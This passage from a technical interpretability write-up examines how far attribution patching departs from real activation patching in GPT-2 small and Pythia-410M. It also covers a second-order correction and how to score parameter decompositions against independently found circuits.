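For the five attention heads with the largest true effects, attribution patching's average error ranged from 7 to 69 percent of the range of true effects, over 14 combinations of model and task. These errors can change the resulting circuit slightly or substantially. In GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task, head 4.11 ranked seventh by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A circuit limited to 20 heads would leave it out. A decomposition that correctly included it would lose precision, although with 19 of 20 heads in common the Jaccard score would still be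 0.90. On the task about later years, the five highest-ranked heads overlapped with those from real patching by only 70 percent on average. A decomposition that ranked the heads exactly as real patching does would therefore score 0.70 against the approximate ranking.

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by computing the second-order term, which takes one extra backward pass. A five-step version of this correction raised the 70 percent overlap to 83 percent. They decide which estimates need correcting by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 identified 89 percent of those whose error exceeded 50 percent, but it flagged 40 percent of all components, most of which had smaller errors. On the "Mary and John" task in that model, a one-step correction raised the error from 22 to 47 percent, while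 a five-step correction lowered it to 18 percent.

For an agreement score, it may be simpler to run real patching on every unit in the two disputed parts. These units are usually far fewer than the network's edges, and the comparison depends only on them.

Real patching of single components isn't a complete reference either. It misses backup components, and Zhang and Wang note that patching several components together adds interaction terms that their correction leaves out. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) similarly warns that accurate estimates for isolated components don't guarantee a faithful circuit.

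Circuits found by pruning can also fail because some units change their role once the rest of the network is gone. This happened in the replication of weight-sparse transformers that produced a circuit for a nonsense task. In one pruned circuit, a unit's activation at the end of the sentence depended on the gender of the first name, but in the full model its activation there didn't depend on the first name at all. In another circuit, the one remaining attention head spread its attention evenly, although the same head attended strongly to the name in the full model. Comparing each unit's activations in the circuit and in the full model would catch both problems. If they differ, there is no reason to expect a decomposition of the full model to agree with the circuit.

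### Comparisons in language models

Published comparisons with known mechanisms tend to be qualitative. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several later layers, on GPT-2 small and compared them with the neurons that earlier work had found for predicting an end year later than a given starting year. Many features promoted large numbers. But the numbers the neurons promote shift with the starting year, while the most influential feature for the answer "18" showed no clear shift and could promote 62 even after a starting year of 90. The features came from the graph for a single prompt with the year 1711, which may account for some of the difference. Both the features and the neurons describe activations, so this comparison doesn't test parameter decomposition.

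Cao and colleagues come closest to the comparison needed here by matching weight components to known head roles on the "Mary and John" task. But their match isn't fully independent of the reference, because they searched with the published circuit in mind and checked selected connections partly with attribution patching.

It is unclear whether anyone has published a numerical agreement score between a parameter decomposition and an independently found circuit in a language model. The same study reports a "matching score", but this measures whether a component and the activation feature it affects have similar meanings. It would be unrelated to an agreement score even if the two had similar values. An agreement score for the "Mary and John" components would have to count circuit roles with no matching component and components that affect the task but have no role in the circuit.
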